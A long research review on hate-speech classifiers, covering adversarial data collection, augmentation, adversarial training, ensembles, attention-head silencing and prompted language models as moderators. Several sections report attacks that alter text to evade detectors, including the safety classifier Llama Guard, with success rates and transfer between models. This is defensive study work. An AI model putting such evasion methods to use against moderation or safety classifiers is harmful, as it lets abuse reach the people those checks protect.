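The most direct remedy is to pay people to find a classifier's mistakes and then train it on them. In *Learning from the Worst*, Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues (2020) did this in four rounds, using a method called dynamic data collection. They began with a RoBERTa model trained on 468,928 entries from 11 public datasets. Twenty trained annotators wrote hateful and harmless posts and saw at once whether the model classified each one correctly. Other annotators checked the labels. After each round, the team retrained the model on the new entries as well, and the annotators tried to fool the new version.

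In the first round, annotators relied on their own ideas. In the second, they worked from a list of known weaknesses. In the last two, they looked for inspiration in real hateful posts, which they had to change substantially. From the second round on, half of the entries were versions of other entries with a small edit that reversed the label, such as changing "GROUP are a threat to this town" to "GROUP are not a threat to this town". The final dataset has 41,255 entries, 54% of them hateful.

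| Round | Entries | Share that fooled the model | Hateful entries | Harmless entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11,157 | 54.7% | 49.2% | 64.6% |
| 2 | 9,996 | 34.3% | 29.7% | 38.9% |
| 3 | 9,950 | 27.8% | 35.1% | 20.5% |
| 4 | 10,152 | 27.7% | 31.7% | 23.7% |

The paper's text swaps the hateful and harmless figures for the first and last rounds, but only the order shown here matches the entry counts. Over all rounds, the model misclassified 18.2% of threats and 46.4% of implicitly hostile entries.

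These error rates measure progress imperfectly. The annotators became more skilled, which hides some of the improvement, but they also wrote the small edits without seeing the model's response, which may explain part of the drop after round 1. The macro F1 scores in this table give a fairer comparison because every model was tested on the same held-out entries.

| Training data | Round 1 test | Round 2 test | Round 3 test | Round 4 test |
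|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public datasets | 44.8 | 54.4 | 66.1 | 60.9 |
| Public datasets and round 1 | 90.2 | 66.1 | 62.9 | 60.9 |
| Public datasets and rounds 1–2 | 91.4 | 77.1 | 77.0 | 74.8 |
| Public datasets and rounds 1–3 | 92.0 | 78.0 | 75.9 | 76.0 |
| Round 2 only | 80.7 | 76.5 | 77.4 | 74.9 |

None of these models had trained on round 4, so the last column is the best test of whether the gains carry over. Training on the round 1 entries raised the score on the round 1 test set by 45 points but did not improve the score on round 4. Adding the round 2 entries raised the round 4 score by 14 points. A model trained on only the roughly 8,000 training entries from round 2 did nearly as well as the best model, and far better than one trained on all the public datasets. Round 2 introduced both the list of weaknesses and the small edits, so the results do not show which of them helped.

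Accuracy on HateCheck, the suite of functional tests, rose from 60% for the first model to 95% for the last. The last model correctly classified 95% of the hateful cases and 93% of the harmless ones, whereas the second had classified only 67% of the harmless cases correctly. But HateCheck was not a fully independent test, because the list of weaknesses included much of what it tests, and 21 entries match HateCheck cases apart from capitals and punctuation.

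In *Hatemoji*, Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) added three rounds on emoji. They started with a version of DeBERTa, another successor of BERT, trained on the public datasets and the entries from all four earlier rounds. Ten annotators produced 5,912 entries, half of which were again small edits. The model's training data contained few emoji, and at first it misclassified more than 60% of the annotators' posts. That rate fell by 24 percentage points after one round of retraining, but by only one more after the next.

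The test scores levelled off just as quickly. With about 2,000 new examples, F1 on the emoji entries rose from 0.49 to 0.77, while F1 on the earlier text entries fell only from 0.85 to 0.84. Two further rounds brought no improvement. The starting score on the emoji entries was low partly because annotators had written many of them to fool that model. On a separate suite of 3,930 emoji tests, accuracy rose from 78% to 88%. But the retrained models still had trouble with group names. After one or two rounds, they wrongly flagged more than half of the neutral sentences of the form "My new manager is GROUP".

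### Drift from natural text

Posts written to fool a model may not resemble what people write online. Vidgen and colleagues found that some annotators filled in the same sentence pattern for one group after another, a practice the team then banned, and that others wrote unrealistic posts. The model also scored lower on entries by annotators whose work it had not trained on. Kirk and colleagues add that annotators can run out of ideas.

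The best evidence on whether this matters comes from other language tasks. Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) report in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* that an earlier experiment, *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* (2021), found that one round of training data written by people to fool a model improved accuracy only on tests written the same way.

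Wallace and colleagues tested whether more rounds would help. Crowd workers wrote statements about ten short passages, and the model had to decide whether each statement followed from the passage. One group saw no model, one worked against a fixed model, and one worked against a model that the team retrained after every round. Each group wrote 550 statements a round for 20 rounds. The team then trained a model on each group's data and tested all three models on about 1,000 statements that researchers had written without a model.

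Over the first four rounds, ordinary data gave the best results. By the end, the model trained on the third group's data made 26% fewer errors than the one trained on ordinary data. The third group's data also had more varied vocabulary and grammar, so it did not become narrower, as had been feared. But the experiment ran 20 rounds on ten passages, which is far more concentrated than anything in hate-speech research.

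One hate-speech project stopped after four rounds and the other after three, within or close to the range where ordinary data was better in this experiment. Neither had a comparison group of annotators who wrote posts without a model to fool, so it is unclear how much of their gain came from trying to fool the classifier and how much came from trained annotators writing thousands of varied, carefully checked posts.

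### Small edits that reverse the label

Training on the edited posts in these datasets is itself a remedy, called counterfactual augmentation. An annotator changes as little of a post as possible to turn it from hateful to harmless, or the reverse. Most words then appear under both labels, so a classifier can't use them to predict the label and has to rely on what changed.

*Counterfactually Augmented Data and Unintended Bias* (Sen, Samory and colleagues, 2022) examined whether a classifier trained on counterfactually edited sentences might learn that a group's name itself makes a sentence hateful. If an annotator turns "I hate GROUP" into "I hate Mondays", the group name is the only difference between the hateful sentence and the harmless one.

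The team trained BERT and a simpler word-counting model either on original posts alone or on mixtures of original and edited posts. The hate-speech data came from the project by Vidgen and colleagues. In the sexism data, all the edited posts were non-sexist versions of sexist ones. The team tested the models on HateCheck and on tweets, taken from other datasets, that mention groups or contain gendered words. Each cell gives the figure for BERT trained without edited posts, then the figure for BERT trained with them.

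| Test | Macro F1 | Harmless posts flagged | Hateful or sexist posts missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate, tweets that mention groups | 0.60 / 0.65 | 36% / 43% | 44% / 24% |
| Sexism, tweets with gendered words | 0.57 / 0.65 | 16% / 37% | 64% / 33% |
| Hate, HateCheck | 0.67 / 0.88 | 24% / 8% | 35% / 13% |
| Sexism, HateCheck cases about women | 0.49 / 0.53 | 32% / 49% | 57% / 41% |

Training with edited posts raised F1 in every test, but it also increased false flags in three of the four. The simpler model had more false flags in all four. On tweets with gendered words, BERT's false-flag rate more than doubled.

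Some of this increase occurs because the classifier flags more posts of every kind. Lowering the classification threshold would also have raised both false flags and recall, and Sen and colleagues do not compare the models at equal recall. Their comparison of different kinds of edit is better evidence that group names contribute to the increase. Models trained on edits to identity words had the most false flags on HateCheck. For hate speech, mixing these edits with others, such as added negations, reduced false flags without lowering F1.

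False flags fell in only one test, BERT's detection of hate on HateCheck. The model trained with edited posts correctly accepted sentences such as "I absolutely adore GROUP", which the other model had flagged. Sen and colleagues point out that 55% of the edits in the hate-speech data changed words for feelings, for example from "hate" to "love". HateCheck's harmless cases contain many of the same reversals, so the large gain there is partly due to the test's similarity to the training edits. The same model wrongly flagged 43% of harmless real tweets that mention groups.

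### Cleaning text before classification

Text normalisation converts unusual spellings and symbols into standard ones before the classifier processes a post, so the classifier itself doesn't have to change. *DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026), a paper on detecting machine-written text, describes a typical sequence that replaces look-alike characters with ordinary letters, standardises punctuation, strips accents, deletes invisible characters and collapses extra spaces. The steps take almost no time, and running them twice gives the same result as running them once.

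An earlier version of that system normalised both the training texts and the texts it had to classify. The current version normalises only the texts it classifies, because normalising the training data had removed altered examples the classifier could learn from. The paper does not test this change on hate speech, but the same reasoning should apply if the training data contain altered posts.

Normalisation helps only with changes that have a known correction. Chai, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content*, note that spelling correction works well against altered characters and can undo some replacements with rare synonyms. It does little against common synonyms or rewritten sentences, because these contain no error to correct.

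Normalising text can also remove meaning. Stripping accents turns the French words péché ("sin") and pêche ("peach") into the same string. Converting text to lower case hides the insult in a spelling like "repubLIEcans". Some sentences in Hatemoji's tests are hateful only because a disgusted face follows neutral text, so deleting the emoji would make them harmless. A platform that normalises posts therefore needs to measure false flags and misses on unaltered posts too, in each language it covers.

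### Adversarial training

Another method is adversarial training, in which a program alters training examples to raise the classifier's error, and the classifier then learns to label the altered versions correctly. Altering posts one word at a time is slow, so many teams alter the vectors that represent the words instead.

*Gradient Masters at BLP-2025 Task 1* (2025) applies a simple version of this to Bengali hate speech. Let x be the word vectors of a post, y its label and J the training penalty. The gradient ∇J shows how the penalty changes when each number in x changes. The method moves every number a small step ε in the direction that raises the penalty:

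Δ = ε × sign(∇J(x, y))

It then trains on a weighted average of the penalties for the original and shifted posts:

J′ = α J(x, y) + (1 − α) J(x + Δ, y)

The Bengali system uses ε = 0.1 and α = 0.5. Suppose the network gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 for the original post but 0.5 for the shifted one. The penalties, −log p, are 0.11 and 0.69, so their average is 0.40. Raising the probability for the original post can reduce this average only a little, because most of the penalty comes from the shifted one.

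The method needs only one step per example and takes half the training time of a stronger version that uses many steps. But a shifted vector may not correspond to any real word, and a misspelling or paraphrase may move the vectors much further than ε. Tests on altered text are needed to find out whether the training helps against real alterations.

Chai and colleagues ran such a test, though with a different form of adversarial training, which adds altered texts to the training set. Their detailed results are for a dataset of Twitter rumours, not hate speech. They also used a hate-speech dataset called ETHOS, but its test set has only 100 comments, about 44 of them hateful, so classifying a single hateful comment differently would change recall by more than two percentage points. The table gives the success rates of four attacks on a BERT rumour detector with various defences.

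| Defence | Characters | Words | Sentences | Several levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.9% | 58.3% | 43.6% | 75.0% |
| Adversarial training | 50.6% | 48.7% | 39.7% | 63.4% |
| Language model restores the text | 19.4% | 21.0% | 19.8% | 34.5% |
| Average over rewordings | 16.0% | 16.4% | 23.3% | 31.9% |
| Average over rewordings and five detectors | 12.1% | 15.2% | 15.0% | 19.7% |

Adversarial training lowered the success rates by only 4 to 12 points. A more flexible kind of normalisation, in which a language model rewrites the post in plain form before classification, worked much better.

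### Several rewordings and several detectors

The last two rows of the table are the team's own method. A language model writes N rewordings of a post that keep its meaning. The detector scores the post and all the rewordings, and the final score is their average:

average = (p₀ + p₁ + … + p_N) / (N + 1)

If an altered harmful post scores 0.2 and four rewordings of it score 0.7, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.7, the average of the five scores is 0.6. A detector with a threshold of 0.5 would then flag the post, though it would have missed the altered version alone. This works when the altered post scores low because of its particular wording. If the detector can't detect the underlying idea, it will miss the rewordings too.

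The full system, ARHOCD, combines the rewordings with five detectors from the same family as BERT. It learns how much weight to give each prediction, and adversarial training improves both the detectors and the weights. Chai and colleagues trained it on altered texts from three attacks and tested it against those attacks and a fourth. The three known attacks succeeded 10.6% of the time and the fourth succeeded 13.2% of the time, compared with about 15% when the fourth was used against the best rival methods.

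Removing adversarial training lowered accuracy under attack by 3.9 points for the known attacks and 3.6 for the new one, which the system had not trained on, so the training helped almost as much against the new attack. Having several detectors helped more against the new attack than against the known ones. With BERT alone instead of five detectors, F1 fell by 18.7 points for the new attack and 8.9 for the known ones.

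However, the new attack partly overlapped with the three used in training. It alters the most influential words at several levels, and the training attacks had already covered characters, words and sentences. All the systems were also tested on the same altered texts, so the team apparently did not rerun the attacks against each finished system. Someone who could probe ARHOCD itself might fool it more often.

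Detectors in an ensemble can also share weaknesses. Chai and colleagues cite an experiment in which texts altered to fool one kind of neural network also fooled BERT 90.2% of the time. Running a system like this takes a lot of computation, too. With five detectors checking the original post and four rewordings, every post needs a call to a language model and 25 classifications.

### Silencing parts of the network

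*Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation* (Furniturewala and Zubiaga, 2025, revised 2026) examines the components of individual detectors instead of adding more detectors. BERT and RoBERTa each contain 144 attention heads, small components that pass information between words. The researchers replaced the output of one head at a time with zeros and measured how the network's accuracy changed. If the network classifies altered texts correctly without a head's output, that head may be part of the reason the alterations cause errors.

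Both models were trained on Jigsaw data and on ToxiGen, the machine-generated dataset about minority groups. The paper describes the Jigsaw texts as Wikipedia comments, but the competition it cites and the identity labels it uses point to Civil Comments. An attack program with full access to each model then replaced words in 7,400 test texts to make toxic texts look harmless and harmless ones look toxic.

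| | BERT, Jigsaw | RoBERTa, Jigsaw | BERT, ToxiGen | RoBERTa, ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on balanced data | 78.4% | 79.9% | 82.4% | 86.0% |
| Successful attacks | 5,026 (67.9%) | 2,415 (32.6%) | 5,116 (69.1%) | 4,496 (60.8%) |
| Reported accuracy on altered texts | 0.06% | 0.21% | 0.20% | 0.09% |
| Gain from silencing one head | 50.5 points | 70.4 points | 23.6 points | 23.5 points |
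| Gain from silencing five heads | 84.9 points | 76.7 points | 34.1 points | 38.9 points |

#### Accuracy before and after the attack

On Jigsaw texts in their natural proportions, the models had accuracies of 93% to 95%. That sounds better than the 78% to 80% on balanced data, but only 583 of the 7,400 texts (7.9%) were toxic, so a program that flagged nothing would score 92.1%. The two accuracies together show how much toxicity a model caught. Let r be the share of toxic texts it flagged and s the share of harmless texts it left alone. For RoBERTa,

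(r + s) / 2 = 0.799 and 0.079r + 0.921s = 0.945

If the rates were the same in both test sets, RoBERTa's recall (r) was about 0.63 and s was about 0.97, which means RoBERTa missed more than a third of the toxic comments before anyone altered them. The same calculation gives a recall of about 0.59 for BERT.

Furniturewala and Zubiaga conclude that the attacks reduced every model to near-zero accuracy, but their near-zero figures cover only the successful attacks, which the models got wrong by definition. A success rate of 33% cannot bring a model from 94% accuracy down to zero. RoBERTa's reported accuracy of 0.21% matches 5 out of the 2,415 successful attacks on it, while no whole number out of 7,400 rounds to 0.21%. The two halves into which the researchers later split their altered texts also add up exactly to the number of successful attacks.

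Subtracting the successful attacks from the original accuracy gives a rough minimum for accuracy under attack across all 7,400 texts. This minimum is 27% for BERT and 62% for RoBERTa on Jigsaw, and 13% for BERT and 25% for RoBERTa on ToxiGen. Accuracy still dropped a lot, but the models did not fail completely.

#### What the silenced heads do

Silencing one attention head in RoBERTa corrected its predictions for 70.4% of the successful attacks on Jigsaw texts. When the researchers chose heads using half of the altered texts and tested them on the other half, the results differed by at most one point. They report that silencing two heads lowered accuracy on unaltered Jigsaw texts by 0.2 to 0.6 points.

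Those figures look much less impressive once the successful attacks are separated by label. At most 583 of the 5,026 successful attacks on BERT using Jigsaw can have involved toxic texts, so at least 88% made the model flag harmless comments. For RoBERTa, the share was at least 76%. A program that flagged nothing would classify all of these harmless comments correctly, so it would "recover" more than silencing one head did in either model.

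The researchers' own test with different proportions of toxic text confirms the problem. Silencing two heads in RoBERTa corrected 87.1% of the altered texts when 10% of them were toxic, but 9.9% when 90% were toxic. The results in between lie close to a straight line, which implies that silencing corrected nearly all the harmless texts and almost none of the toxic ones.

The loss on unaltered text rose in the same way, from 1.7 points when 10% of the texts were toxic to 36.9 points when 90% were. Extrapolating to only toxic texts gives a loss of about 41 points, which would leave RoBERTa catching only about one toxic comment in five. Furniturewala and Zubiaga describe these heads as detectors of toxic text. Silencing them mostly makes the classifier flag fewer comments, and the overall loss looks small only because toxic comments are rare in the test data.

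ToxiGen is a fairer test for RoBERTa because about 45% of its altered texts were toxic. Silencing two heads corrected between 27% and 38% of the altered texts, depending on the proportions, and lowered performance on unaltered text by at most 2.4 points. This effect is smaller, but the corrected texts include toxic ones that the classifier had missed.

#### Comparison with retraining

The researchers compared three methods: silencing two heads, adversarial training on shifted word vectors, and augmentation, which added one altered text to the training data for every three unaltered ones. Each cell gives the percent accuracy on successfully altered texts, then on unaltered texts.

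| | BERT, Jigsaw | RoBERTa, Jigsaw | BERT, ToxiGen | RoBERTa, ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.0 / 94.9 | 0.0 / 94.5 | 0.2 / 82.3 | 0.0 / 86.2 |
| Two heads silenced | 66.0 / 94.7 | 73.1 / 93.9 | 29.1 / 81.4 | 29.8 / 85.5 |
| Adversarial training | 42.7 / 95.0 | 69.0 / 94.9 | 35.0 / 83.2 | 38.7 / 86.9 |
| Augmentation | 65.8 / 88.7 | 59.1 / 83.6 | 45.3 / 82.9 | 58.9 / 86.5 |

On ToxiGen, augmentation was clearly the best defence and did not reduce accuracy on unaltered text. On Jigsaw, it reduced that accuracy by 6.1 points for BERT and 10.9 for RoBERTa, which left both models less accurate than a program that flags nothing. Furniturewala and Zubiaga attribute the difference to the structure of the networks, which rely on one dominant head for Jigsaw and on many heads for ToxiGen. The datasets also differ in their proportions of toxic text, another possible explanation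 that the experiment does not rule out.

Adversarial training was unstable on Jigsaw. RoBERTa's accuracy on altered texts fell from 69.0% after one pass through the training data to 12.4% after two, while its accuracy on unaltered texts fell by only 1.4 points. The table shows the best of ten passes. The researchers blame the dominant head, but since most of these altered texts are harmless, a slight change in how readily the model flags text could also change the score a lot.

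The percentages match whole numbers out of a tenth of the successful attacks (RoBERTa's 59.1% is 143 out of 242), so the defences were apparently all tested on the same texts. The program had altered those texts to fool the original models, so the figures don't measure how well a defended model would resist new attacks aimed at it. The models trained with augmentation also had an advantage, because their training data included changes made by the same program.

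#### Differences between groups and a larger model

The study also breaks down the effect of silencing two heads by the group a text mentions. In BERT on Jigsaw, silencing them corrected 49.7% of the successful attacks on texts about Black people and 57.5% of those on texts about white people. Some religious and disability groups had much higher figures, but several had fewer than 30 texts. Furniturewala and Zubiaga interpret the differences as unequal vulnerability. However, the figures measure how often silencing reverses a successful attack, so a group could have a low figure even if attacks on its texts rarely succeed.

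The researchers attacked Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier with 8 billion parameters, by altering 2,000 ToxiGen texts, and they report success on 80.5% of them. The classifier was only about 69% accurate on unaltered ToxiGen texts, so it had probably already misclassified some of the texts counted as successes. Silencing one head raised its accuracy on 1,000 successfully altered texts from 3.3% to 40.6%, but the researchers did not measure whether this lowered its accuracy on unaltered texts.

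Texts altered to fool BERT or RoBERTa were less effective against Llama Guard, which misclassified 8% to 15% of the ToxiGen texts it had classified correctly before the change. Among toxic texts alone, which matter most for evasion, the share was 31% to 42%. A second, quite different classifier would therefore still catch many posts that evaded the first, but far from all.

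## Large language models used as hate-speech classifiers

Most of the classifiers discussed so far learned to detect hate from thousands of labelled posts. A large language model can classify a post without that training. In zero-shot prompting, a user asks the model whether the post is hateful, often including a definition of hate speech or a platform's rules. Few-shot prompting adds a few labelled examples.

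Prompted models tend to do better on functional tests than on real posts. *Can Prompting LLMs Unlock Hate Speech Detection across Languages?* (2025) tested Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, Aya-101 and BloomZ in eight languages other than English. The models beat fine-tuned encoders (BERT-like models) on functional tests but trailed them on most datasets of real posts. The models were small or already old in 2025, so the result is weak evidence about the best models of the time.

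*xList-Hate* reported a similar pattern for a larger model in 2026. The table gives AUCs for Gemma 3 27B and fine-tuned BERT. The researchers asked Gemma for a yes-or-no answer and gave it no examples. The last column averages the AUCs of BERT models trained on datasets other than the test set.

| Test data | Gemma, prompted | BERT, same dataset | BERT, other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| HateXplain | 0.605 | 0.866 | 0.685 |
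| Measuring Hate Speech | 0.679 | 0.869 | 0.634 |
| Stormfront | 0.806 | 0.845 | 0.787 |
| ETHOS | 0.832 | – | 0.749 |
| HateCheck | 0.868 | – | 0.641 |

BERT scores higher than Gemma, a far larger model, whenever BERT is trained and tested on posts from the same dataset. When BERT is trained on a different dataset, Gemma scores higher on four of the five test sets, most clearly on HateCheck. So part of BERT's lead comes from learning how a particular team chose and labelled its posts.

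The comparison may also understate what Gemma can do. The researchers took its score from the probabilities of "yes" and "no":

score = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no))

These probabilities were read after the model had written a short justification. By then the answer is usually fixed, so most scores are probably close to 0 or 1. An AUC calculated from such scores measures little more than balanced accuracy does, while BERT's scores can rank posts much more finely.

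### What the prompt changes

A model that is prompted rather than trained on Waseem and Hovy's dataset can't learn from it that "football" predicts sexism, or how that team labeled borderline posts. It still keeps any biases from its general training, such as the harsher ratings of African American English that Törnberg measured. The prompt partly replaces training labels in defining hate speech, so its wording matters. *'Ghaib in Translation' aka Unseen Harm* (2026), a study of hate-speech detection in Urdu, cites evidence that the wording of the definition significantly changes zero-shot results. It also cites a study of three South Asian languages in which translating posts into English first worked better than prompting in the original language.

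Instructions unrelated to the definition can also affect how a model classifies posts. *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation* (2025) had models answer as people with different political views. Qwen2.5-32B and Llama 3.1 70B flagged more hate against the left when playing a left-leaning person and more hate against the right when playing a right-leaning one. *Confident, Calibrated, or Complicit* (Selvaganapathy and Nasim, 2026) found that such roles influenced "uncensored" models, which have few safeguards, more than ordinary ones. The ordinary models were also more accurate (69.0% versus 64.1%). All the models were overconfident, so a platform could not rely on a model's stated certainty to decide which posts need a human moderator.

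Prompted models sometimes give no usable answer. In *Evaluating ChatGPT's Performance for Multilingual and Emoji-based Hate Speech Detection*, Das, Pandey and Mukherjee (2023) gave gpt-3.5-turbo a definition of hate speech and the HateCheck cases in 11 languages. The model left 3.5% of the Arabic cases unlabelled, including 19% of those with harmless profanity. Dropping such cases can inflate a model's score, because refusals are most common on texts with slurs or swear words. Counting every refusal as a flag would penalise people who quote abuse to condemn it. The xList-Hate team instead forced a decision by taking whichever of "yes" or "no" was the more probable next word.

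### Classifiers that read a policy

Some companies train language models specifically to apply written rules. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* describes two open-weight models that receive the developer's policy along with the text to classify. A platform that changes its rules can edit the policy instead of collecting new labels and retraining. *CoPE* (Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues, 2025) reports that Google's ShieldGemma and the moderation services from OpenAI and Mistral have fixed categories instead.

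OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) compares these models with others. In the internal test, each model received several policies at once, and an answer counted as correct only if it was right for every policy. The other two columns give F1 scores on public datasets that cover hate and other harms.

| Model | Right on all policies | OpenAI's 2022 moderation data | ToxicChat |
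|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9 | 79.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9 | 79.9 |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% | 79.8 | 81.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b, without the extra training | 32.5% | 80.4 | 76.7 |
| gpt-oss-20b, without the extra training | 32.1% | 78.7 | 75.9 |

The internal scores understate how accurate the models are on each policy, because a model must be right on every policy at once. With five policies and independent errors, a model that was right 86% of the time on each would be right on all five only 47% of the time (0.86⁵). The extra training raised the internal scores by 12 to 14 points but the public scores by only 3 to 4. OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can do better than a model that reasons from a policy.

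If every training example follows the same policy, a model can memorise which texts are bad and ignore the policy. To prevent this, Chakrabarti and colleagues trained CoPE, a 9-billion-parameter model from the company Zentropi, using texts that one policy forbids and another allows. The model has to use the policy to get both labels right. They call this method contradictory example training. The team, which includes Zentropi employees, reports that CoPE is at least as accurate as much larger models in seven areas, including hate speech.

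A long policy can also be stored outside the prompt. The system in *Classification is a RAG problem* (2025) retrieves passages from a detailed hate-speech policy, including explanations and borderline examples, and bases its decision on them. A moderator can then check which rule the system applied. Whoever writes the policy still has to anticipate the difficult cases, as they would for human annotators.

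### Splitting the judgment into ten questions

*xList-Hate* does not ask a model whether a post is hateful. It asks ten narrower yes-or-no questions, each in a separate prompt with an explanation and a few examples:

- Does the post target a protected group?
- Is it hostile or derogatory?
- Does it contain a slur?
- Does it dehumanise or vilify the group?
- Does it blame the group for society's problems?
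- Does it call for discrimination or exclusion?
- Does it threaten or wish harm?
- Does it encourage violence?
- Does the author endorse the message, or only quote or mock it?
- Would members of the group reasonably feel harmed?

The ten answers go into a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no splits learned from a labelled dataset. One branch covers posts that contain a slur, endorse the message and dehumanise the group, but make no threat and do not blame the group for social problems. About 60% of the training posts on this branch were hateful, so a new post that reaches it gets a score of 0.60. Anyone can read the tree to see why the system flagged a post.

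With Gemma 3 27B, the checklist scored 0.06 to 0.20 higher in AUC than the single question. Splitting the judgment may not explain the whole gain, because the checklist prompts contained examples and the tree learned from labels, while the single question used neither. Fine-tuned Gemma is a fairer comparison, and in this table neither it nor the checklist was trained on the dataset used to test it.

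| Test data | Checklist | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| HateXplain | 0.802 | 0.840 |
| Measuring Hate Speech | 0.779 | 0.804 |
| Stormfront | 0.877 | 0.873 |
| ETHOS | 0.902 | 0.870 |
| HateCheck | 0.925 | 0.939 |

Fine-tuning and the checklist work about equally well on unfamiliar datasets. The researchers tested eight language models with three training datasets each, and fine-tuning had the higher average AUC on the other datasets in 16 of the 24 comparisons. The checklist had the higher average in the remaining eight, but in one of these the fine-tuning seems to have failed, since the fine-tuned Mistral 24B scored 0.524 on HateCheck, close to chance.

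The paper nevertheless claims that the checklist generalises better, based mostly on relative AUC. This measure divides a system's AUC on a new dataset by its AUC on the dataset it was trained on, so a poor score on the training dataset raises the ratio. The highest ratio in the results, 241%, comes from a DeBERTa model with an AUC of 0.149 on its training dataset and 0.358 on HateCheck, both worse than guessing. Toraman and colleagues' recovery ratio avoids this problem by dividing by the score of a model trained on the new dataset.

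The checklist does not remove the underlying model's biases. In one example, it flagged a sentence in what looks like African American English that annotators had labelled not hateful. The researchers call the label a clear mistake, but many Black speakers have reclaimed the "slur" in the sentence, so the annotators may have been right. The checklist is also slow because it uses ten prompts per post. Gemma took 2.7 seconds per post on a single graphics card, or almost 30 hours for about 40,000 posts.

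### Disagreement between systems

Platforms that use different models may enforce different standards. *Model-Dependent Moderation* (Fasching and Lelkes, 2025) compared seven systems on more than 1.3 million artificial sentences about 125 groups. Most were hateful sentences of the form "All GROUP are ...", some followed by a call to action, and the rest were positive or neutral. The four general language models tested (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Mistral Large and DeepSeek V3) all date from 2024.

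Average scores for the hateful sentences ranged from 0.51 for Perspective to 0.94 for Mistral's moderation service. These averages are hard to compare because the systems use different scales. Perspective's score measures toxicity, for example, while the general models rated each sentence on a numerical scale. Comparing two groups within one system avoids this problem.

| System | Hate against Christians | Hate against "woke people" |
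|---|---|---|
| Mistral's moderation service | 0.970 | 0.943 |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 0.814 | 0.417 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.711 | 0.646 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.642 | 0.538 |
| GPT-4o | 0.588 | 0.464 |
| Perspective | 0.588 | 0.508 |

The sentences about the two groups were otherwise identical, but OpenAI's service gave them scores that differed by 0.40. For the other systems in the table, the difference was between 0.03 and 0.12. A large difference may be justified, since many definitions of hate speech protect religion but not political outlook. Fasching and Lelkes gave the general models no definition because they wanted to measure how the models classify hate speech by default. Their results therefore don't show how much the same models' scores would differ under a single written policy.

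The systems also scored positive sentences containing slurs differently. When the slurs were anti-Black, average scores ranged from 0.855 to 0.998 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 0.018 to 0.142 for OpenAI's service. Definitions differ on whether a slur alone makes a post hateful, so either result could be right under some policy. Mistral Large often refused to score sentences with pejorative terms, so its averages are less reliable.

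The services also disagree because their thresholds for flagging a post differ. Fasching and Lelkes inferred from the services' flags that the threshold was about 0.40 for OpenAI's service and 0.63 for Mistral's, so if both gave a post a score of 0.5, only OpenAI's would flag it. *Classification is a RAG problem* applied a cut-off of 0.5 to all the services it compared. If OpenAI's threshold was the same at the time, its service flagged fewer posts in that comparison than it would have in normal use.

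### Hate that takes the form of an argument

HateCheck's hateful sentences are mostly direct. *SoftHateBench* (Su, Inkpen and Japkowicz, 2026) tests "soft" hate, which contains no slurs or threats but appeals to shared values such as safety or tradition to lead readers towards excluding a group. It pairs each of 4,745 hateful posts from older datasets with three machine-written versions of the same position. The first is a plain argument, the second refers to the group only indirectly, and the third also veils the hostility. The table gives the percentage of texts that each system flagged. The last row gives the percentage in which at least two of three annotators found soft hate, based on a sample of 500 texts of each kind.

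| | Original posts | Plain argument | Group indirect | Hostility veiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HateRoBERTa | 68.9 | 12.3 | 3.5 | 3.3 |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 71.2 | 16.5 | 5.2 | 0.6 |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 82.2 | 61.1 | 37.0 | 10.7 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 78.7 | 48.9 | 28.6 | 10.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 83.0 | 35.7 | 18.4 | 24.6 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 97.4 | 73.5 | 56.8 | 42.0 |
| GPT-5 mini | 91.6 | 70.4 | 49.4 | 49.8 |
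| Human annotators | – | 85.0 | 76.0 | 64.0 |

The fine-tuned encoder and the small Llama Guard missed nearly all of the veiled texts. GPT-5 mini flagged half of them, compared with 64% for the annotators. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier and most are small, so the table does not show what the best current models can do.

The way the team selected texts exaggerates the drop between the first two columns. The team kept an original post only if at least eight of eleven detectors flagged it, and several of those detectors were also in the test. It then discarded soft versions that two other detectors recognised as hate. GPT-5 mini and DeepSeek-V3.1 were not among the eleven and still flagged far fewer arguments than original posts, so the selection does not explain the whole drop.

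A model could do well on these texts by flagging everything, since all of them are meant to be hateful. In a separate test, the team added harmless arguments written in the same way. A rough estimate from the published accuracies and macro F1 scores, which assumes that half of the texts were harmless, is that GPT-5 mini caught about 50% of the hateful texts, DeepSeek-V3.1 about 25% and gpt-oss about 11%, while all three accepted at least 95% of the harmless ones.

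Some of the misses may be defensible. GPT-5 mini flagged 85% of the plain arguments against gay and lesbian people but only 20% of those against "elites", a group that few definitions of hate speech protect.

Su and colleagues think the models fail because they do not infer the argument's unstated claim about the group. When the prompt also stated that claim, the share of veiled texts that Qwen3 4B flagged rose from 23.0% to 92.4%. But the claim is itself openly hostile, so the model may simply have reacted to the added sentence. Repeating the experiment with harmless arguments would help distinguish the two explanations.

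### Better understanding or familiar test cases

Scores on HateCheck have risen quickly. In 2023, gpt-3.5-turbo caught nearly all the hateful English cases, but in almost every language it misclassified more than half of the counter speech. Das and colleagues report F1 scores of 99.7 for the hateful English cases and 78.6 for the harmless ones. These can't both be ordinary F1 scores on the same test, because so few errors on one class would put the other near 99 too. Their macro F1 of 89.2 is therefore not comparable with other papers'. *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence to Combat Online Hate* (2024) reports accuracies of 80% to 90% for GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. By 2026, the four models that Wang and Song prompted had balanced accuracies above 95%.

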